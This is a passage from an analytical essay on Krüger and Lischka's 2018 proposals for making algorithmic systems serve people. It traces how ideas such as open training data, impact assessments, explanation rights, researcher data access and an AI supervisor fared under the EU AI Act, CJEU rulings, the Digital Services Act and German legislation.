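Krüger and Lischka also want systems to pursue a variety of goals. A firm could define a good employee by sales, colleagues' opinions or length of service. If it chooses length of service, software may learn to avoid women, because they are statistically more likely to leave after the birth of a child. Once most firms use the same program, its developer's definition applies across the industry, and it may remain in use after society's views have changed. Krüger and Lischka also want a variety of operators and different technical ways of pursuing the same goal.

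Having different systems also lets reviewers compare results. If two programs rank the same applicants differently, reviewers have a reason to find out why. Krüger and Lischka mention software that analyses DNA in criminal cases, where comparing systems is one way to start looking for distortions.

Krüger and Lischka propose three main ways to increase variety, the first of which is open training data. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published in 2009. Many groups competed on it, and the winning program's recognition rate rose from 71.8 percent in 2010 to 97.3 percent in 2017. In face recognition, however, Facebook and Google could train on many millions of their users' pictures, while a well-known public collection had 13,000. Krüger and Lischka want publicly funded researchers to share their data and to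 receive grant money for preparing it. Philipp Otto suggested a European pool that would also include some data from private companies, under clearly defined conditions.

The state can also use its buying power. Public tenders already often include social and environmental conditions, and they could require audits, impact assessments, open standards and labelled training data. Authorities could also develop systems that set an example, though Krüger and Lischka found that the authorities lacked binding standards, expertise and ambition.

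Finally, public money could support projects that no company would find profitable. Germany's Prototype Fund, which the research ministry finances, already helps developers of non-profit software build a first working version. Krüger and Lischka would extend start-up funding to cooperatives and other non-profit operators, and cite the Wikimedia and Mozilla foundations as evidence that such organisations can last.

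### The price of variety

Krüger and Lischka themselves raise several objections to open data. They call it "unthinkable" for privacy reasons that companies would publish their users' photographs. They also ask whether anyone can reliably anonymise large sets of personal data, how to respect companies' legitimate business interests, and how to prevent unwanted uses of data once it is public, but they answer none of these questions. Open data is therefore most promising where it contains little personal information, but much of the software that matters for social inclusion learns from records about people.

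Shared data can also produce shared mistakes, a problem Krüger and Lischka do not raise. They note that accuracy on ImageNet varied with skin colour. If ten developers train on the same pictures, their programs may well fail on the same faces, and the one-in-ten-billion calculation no longer holds. Open data makes it easier to enter the market, but it does not ensure that newcomers' systems will make different mistakes. Similarly, tender conditions can improve the quality of what the state buys, but large suppliers may find them easier to meet than small ones.

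More systems also mean more audits. Krüger and Lischka acknowledge that auditing takes a lot of resources and want reviewers to set priorities, but they do not treat the extra work as a drawback of diversity. OpenSSL had essentially one full-time employee, although a large part of the internet relied on it. Ten rival libraries would have limited the damage from any one flaw, but each might have received even less attention. Reviewers could reduce some of the work by running all the programs in a field on the same test cases.

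The argument for diversity is also weaker for public authorities than for employers. A job applicant gains from a second firm that judges differently, but it would be unfair if two welfare claimants with identical circumstances got different decisions because different programs handled their files. An authority could still run a second program in the background and investigate the cases where their results differ.

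### New York's task force

Krüger and Lischka cite the law behind New York City's task force on algorithms as an example of how a government could set conditions for its own software. They say the law called for a group of experts to develop criteria for choosing future systems.

Julia Powles had reason to doubt that the task force would get the cooperation it needed. The public could not easily find out how much the city spent on algorithmic services or how much of New Yorkers' data it shared with contractors, and even the council had struggled to get answers. She also criticised the law for not addressing how the city could "exercise some muscle" with the companies that supplied the systems. Krüger and Lischka do not return to these doubts when they recommend the law as a model.

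The task force published its report in November 2019. It recommended that the city create a central structure to guide its agencies in using such systems, and the mayor set up a new post for an algorithms officer. The members included computer scientists and lawyers who knew the subject well, but they had no power to make agencies hand over a full list of the systems the city was using. They never received one, so their recommendations remained general.

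## What became of the proposals?

Several ideas from the 2018 paper are now law, or will be once the EU's deadlines arrive. This is weak evidence that lawmakers read the paper, because Krüger and Lischka had mostly collected ideas that others were already recommending to governments. Tutt had argued for an agency, Shneiderman for impact assessments, and three Oxford researchers for counterfactual explanations, so lawmakers could have taken the ideas directly from them.

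### Who took notice

The shorter chapter, *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, brought the proposals to people who study public administration. It appeared in 2018 in *(Un)berechenbar?*, a volume from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS, and its catalogue record lists it as reviewed. Krüger and Lischka consulted one of the chapter's web sources in November 2017, half a year before the working paper came out, so they may have written the two texts at the same time.

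The chapter differs from the paper in places. In it, Krüger and Lischka suggest that welfare associations should be able to sue, because these associations see first-hand which systems are in use and how they affect people. They do not mention the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. They also propose a "commons" of training data run by bodies other than companies, and point to a Michigan bank of dried blood samples that trustees manage on the public's behalf. They concede that such a commons would be hard to finance, because serving the public good is not necessarily profitable in business terms.

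A chapter by Krüger and Lischka themselves doesn't show that their proposals influenced others, and the traces that are easy to find elsewhere are slight. A post on an internet forum about humane technology, *Discussion paper "Machines in the Service of Humankind"*, repeats the foundation's summary, and a catalogue of European documents lists the English edition with its summary. Neither includes any discussion of the paper's arguments. The Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT thanked Krüger, among other experts, for advice on a policy paper about AI, but added that the experts did not necessarily share the policy paper's conclusions. This is evidence that people valued her expertise, but it would be a stretch to treat it as evidence of the report's influence.

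In October 2019, the German government's Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) delivered an opinion that resembles the working paper, but the resemblance doesn't show that the paper influenced it. According to the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, the commission recommended a national "competence centre for algorithmic systems", better-equipped authorities and an EU regulation. It also sorted systems into levels, with a full or partial ban at level five for applications whose potential for harm is unacceptable. The legal scholar Mario Martini, one of the people whose ideas Krüger and Lischka had collected, sat on the commission. Katharina Zweig, who had suggested the "package leaflet" for algorithms, was a member of the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, which reported in 2020. Martini and Zweig could have brought their ideas to these bodies directly,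 without the working paper.

### What the foundation did next

Krüger and Lischka had complained that nobody knew what the German public understood about algorithms. The foundation published a survey on this in the same month as their paper, so it must have commissioned the survey before the paper came out. In *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt*, Fischer and Petersen (2018) reported that 45 percent of respondents could think of nothing when they heard the word "algorithm". Grzymek and Puntschuh's 2019 survey of the whole EU, *What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms*, found that 48 percent did not know what an algorithm was, while 74 percent wanted stricter controls. These figures are mostly self-reported and don't measure whether somebody refused a loan would know how to object, which is the skill Krüger and Lischka cared about.

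In March 2019 the foundation and the think tank iRights.Lab published the Algo.Rules, nine rules for people who design and run algorithmic systems. Philipp Otto, whom the working paper cites several times, founded iRights.Lab. Under the rules, developers should document a system's goals and expected effects, label it, make how it works understandable and set up a way to complain. The rules govern procedure, as Krüger and Lischka had recommended for a professional code. They are voluntary and don't settle how to bind developers who don't want to follow them.

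A year later, the foundation and the engineering association VDE proposed a label that would grade systems on matters such as transparency and fairness, much as an energy label grades a refrigerator. The working paper had proposed a similar seal of quality, but for data sets. The foundation continued its work on algorithms in a later project, reframe[Tech], whose website still carries the German announcement of the paper from May 2018. The foundation's support for AlgorithmWatch did not result from the proposals, because the funding began in 2017.

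### The AI Act and its timetable

Bertelsmann Stiftung's announcement, *What strategies are needed to ensure machines serve humankind*, highlighted four proposals: impact assessments, quality seals for data, a right for the Anti-Discrimination Agency to sue, and an agency for algorithms. Three of these now overlap with the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its list of such systems covers largely the same areas as the working paper, including school admissions, recruitment, welfare benefits, credit scores, policing and border control.

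Those duties were to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; deadline for states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions |
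| 2 December 2027 (before the delay, 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk systems in fields such as education, work, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 (before the delay, 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The bans are therefore the part people can already rely on. One forbids software that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. But the Act bans systems based on their purpose. Some of Krüger and Lischka's experts had wanted to forbid machine learning in courts or schools wherever nobody can follow its results, and no rule does this.

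The Act is also limited to "AI systems", and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Centrelink's income averaging would almost certainly fall outside it. A program that assigns school places by a fixed matching procedure might too, even though school admission is on the high-risk list. Krüger and Lischka wrote about algorithmic processes in general, and the Act's narrower scope matters most for the simple systems that public offices like to use.

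### Explanations

Krüger and Lischka objected that the GDPR's duties to explain did not cover software that only advises. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau (C-634/21).

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and it explained the method in outline but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would get no explanation from either company, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the lender could say that it did not know how the score was calculated.

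The ruling fits Krüger and Lischka's claim that advice from software often works like a decision, but a claimant may have to prove that it does. The ruling may well apply to a job centre if its clerks follow the software in almost every case. It probably doesn't apply if they depart from the advice fairly often, and an unemployed person has no easy way to find out how often they do.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement, but it could be enough to tell her how far different data about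 her would have changed the result.

This is very nearly a counterfactual explanation, and the Court has now approved it. It may also reveal more than the version Krüger and Lischka worried about. If the invented bank had to go through all the data it used, it would have to disclose the postcode penalty. The judgment leans towards this fuller account but does not clearly require the bank to explain the effect of varying each item.

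The Court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A national law cannot rule out access whenever a business secret is at stake. Krüger and Lischka had suggested something similar under the name "qualified transparency", but for auditors of whole systems rather than judges in single disputes.

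Both rulings apply now. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that are not automated. When an authority or company relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision, anyone seriously affected may demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article formally began to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of it before December 2027.

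The "data letter" is still missing, so people still have to ask before they can benefit from any of these rights. There has been more progress on social networks, whose ranking software the duties of 2018 did not cover. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main criteria by which they recommend content, and the largest must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

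### Impact assessments

The nearest counterpart to the working paper's impact assessment is Article 27 of the AI Act, which will require an assessment of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before its first use. The duty falls on public bodies, on private organisations that provide public services, and on companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe:

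- how, how often and for how long they will use the system;
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them;
- who will oversee it;
- what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

This duty is among those postponed until December 2027. The GDPR already requires an assessment of risky uses of personal data, but operators do not have to publish it.

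The Act does somewhat better on publicity. Authorities will have to enter a summary of their assessment findings in an EU database, so the public would get part of the inventory that New York's task force never obtained. But entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section, and people can hardly avoid the systems used in those areas. Private employers that use recruitment software usually do not have to carry out such an assessment.

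The larger gap is that Article 27 requires an assessment of a system's possible harms but not of its goals. A hospital could describe the risks of its bed-allocation software in detail without admitting that it had put high occupancy ahead of the quality of care. It also would not have to compare several models for the same task, as Andrew Selbst had proposed for the police. Such an assessment can identify a dangerous system, but it does little to start the debate about goals that Krüger and Lischka wanted to have first.

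The proposed seal of quality for data also has a partial counterpart in the Act. Developers of high-risk systems will have to document where their training data came from and how they selected it, and the Act's annex uses the word "datasheets". They prepare these records for the authorities, and the public sees only a small part.

### Data for researchers

In 2021, AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram after Facebook objected that it broke the terms of use. The study used a browser extension that some 1,500 volunteers had installed. The episode supported Krüger and Lischka's call for standardised access to operators' data.

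Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now lets researchers study publicly accessible data, such as posts and the reactions to them, from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can also apply for internal data, which have been available in principle since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A researcher applies to a national authority and must show independence from commercial interests, disclose the funding, protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the authority approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for example because disclosure would endanger trade secrets, and the authority decides whether to make them.

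This proposal has come closest of the five to working law. In December 2025 the Commission enforced part of it by fining the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The right depends on the platform's size and on the subject of the research, which must concern "systemic risks" such as effects on elections or fundamental rights. It would have helped AlgorithmWatch in 2017 with its study of Google's results for politicians' names. It does not help anyone who wants to test a credit bureau, a recruitment program or the software in a job centre. The working paper focuses more on these than on Instagram.

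### Who may go to court

The expert panel of 2016 wanted the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency to be able to sue. At the start of 2026, the General Equal Treatment Act allowed the agency to advise people, seek a settlement and commission research, but not to bring a case. The agency's head, Ferda Ataman, had asked for that right in 2023.

Two EU directives of 2024 have since added some pressure by requiring member states to give their equality bodies a role in court by 19 June 2026. The bodies must be able to submit observations, and states must also give them at least one of three further powers: suing on behalf of victims, supporting victims in their own cases, or suing in the public interest. A government can comply by adding only the power to support victims, but that would fall short of what the German panel proposed.

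Since October 2023, German consumer associations have been able to sue for compensation on behalf of groups of consumers. In Berlin, a 2020 state law lets recognised associations take the city's authorities to court over discrimination that goes beyond a single case. This is the right of associations to sue (*Verbandsklagerecht*) that Krüger and Lischka had in mind, but it applies only to Berlin's public bodies.

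*Naming something collective does not make it so*, an article on algorithmic discrimination and access to justice, agrees that remedies built around individuals and their data suit the problem badly, but argues that existing class and representative actions are not enough against discrimination in general, let alone discrimination by algorithms. An association that wants to sue still has to find out that the software treats a group worse, and for that it needs data that researchers outside the big platforms cannot get.

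### A German supervisor

Krüger and Lischka proposed combining a central agency with expertise in the existing authorities. In February 2026, the German cabinet approved a bill to implement the AI Act that divides responsibility in a similar way. The bill makes the Federal Network Agency, which regulates electricity, telecommunications and railways, the main supervisor and gives it a centre to coordinate and advise the other authorities. BaFin would supervise AI in finance, and the authorities that already check products such as medical devices would keep that task. An independent chamber inside the Network Agency would supervise AI in sensitive fields such as policing and migration.

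The government missed the EU's August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities. Green members of parliament introduced a motion to speed things up, and a committee reported on it in June 2026 in Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The Left party had meanwhile tabled a motion on the social risks of AI, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues' *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026). According to the committee's report, the party argued that the federal administration had a particular duty to consider those risks when it used AI itself.

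Krüger and Lischka left it unclear whether the agency should approve systems or merely inspect them. The planned supervisor would settle that question. Under the AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems in fields such as recruitment or welfare assess their own compliance. The authority can investigate afterwards, demand corrections and take a system off the market. These powers go well beyond advice but fall well short of Tutt's licensing. Developers may even conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it only prepares a human assessment, unless it profiles people. They have to record their reasons, but this is a check on them only if someone at the authority reads the records.

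The supervisor would also use the Act's definition of AI, so the bill would give no office the task of watching for a badly designed formula in a welfare agency. Krüger and Lischka meant their proposed agency to do this.

None of the five measures is meant to promote a diversity of systems, so the EU could enforce all of them and every employer could still use the same recruitment program. The closest provision is in the Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines on fair terms, but this duty is meant to help competitors and covers only search.
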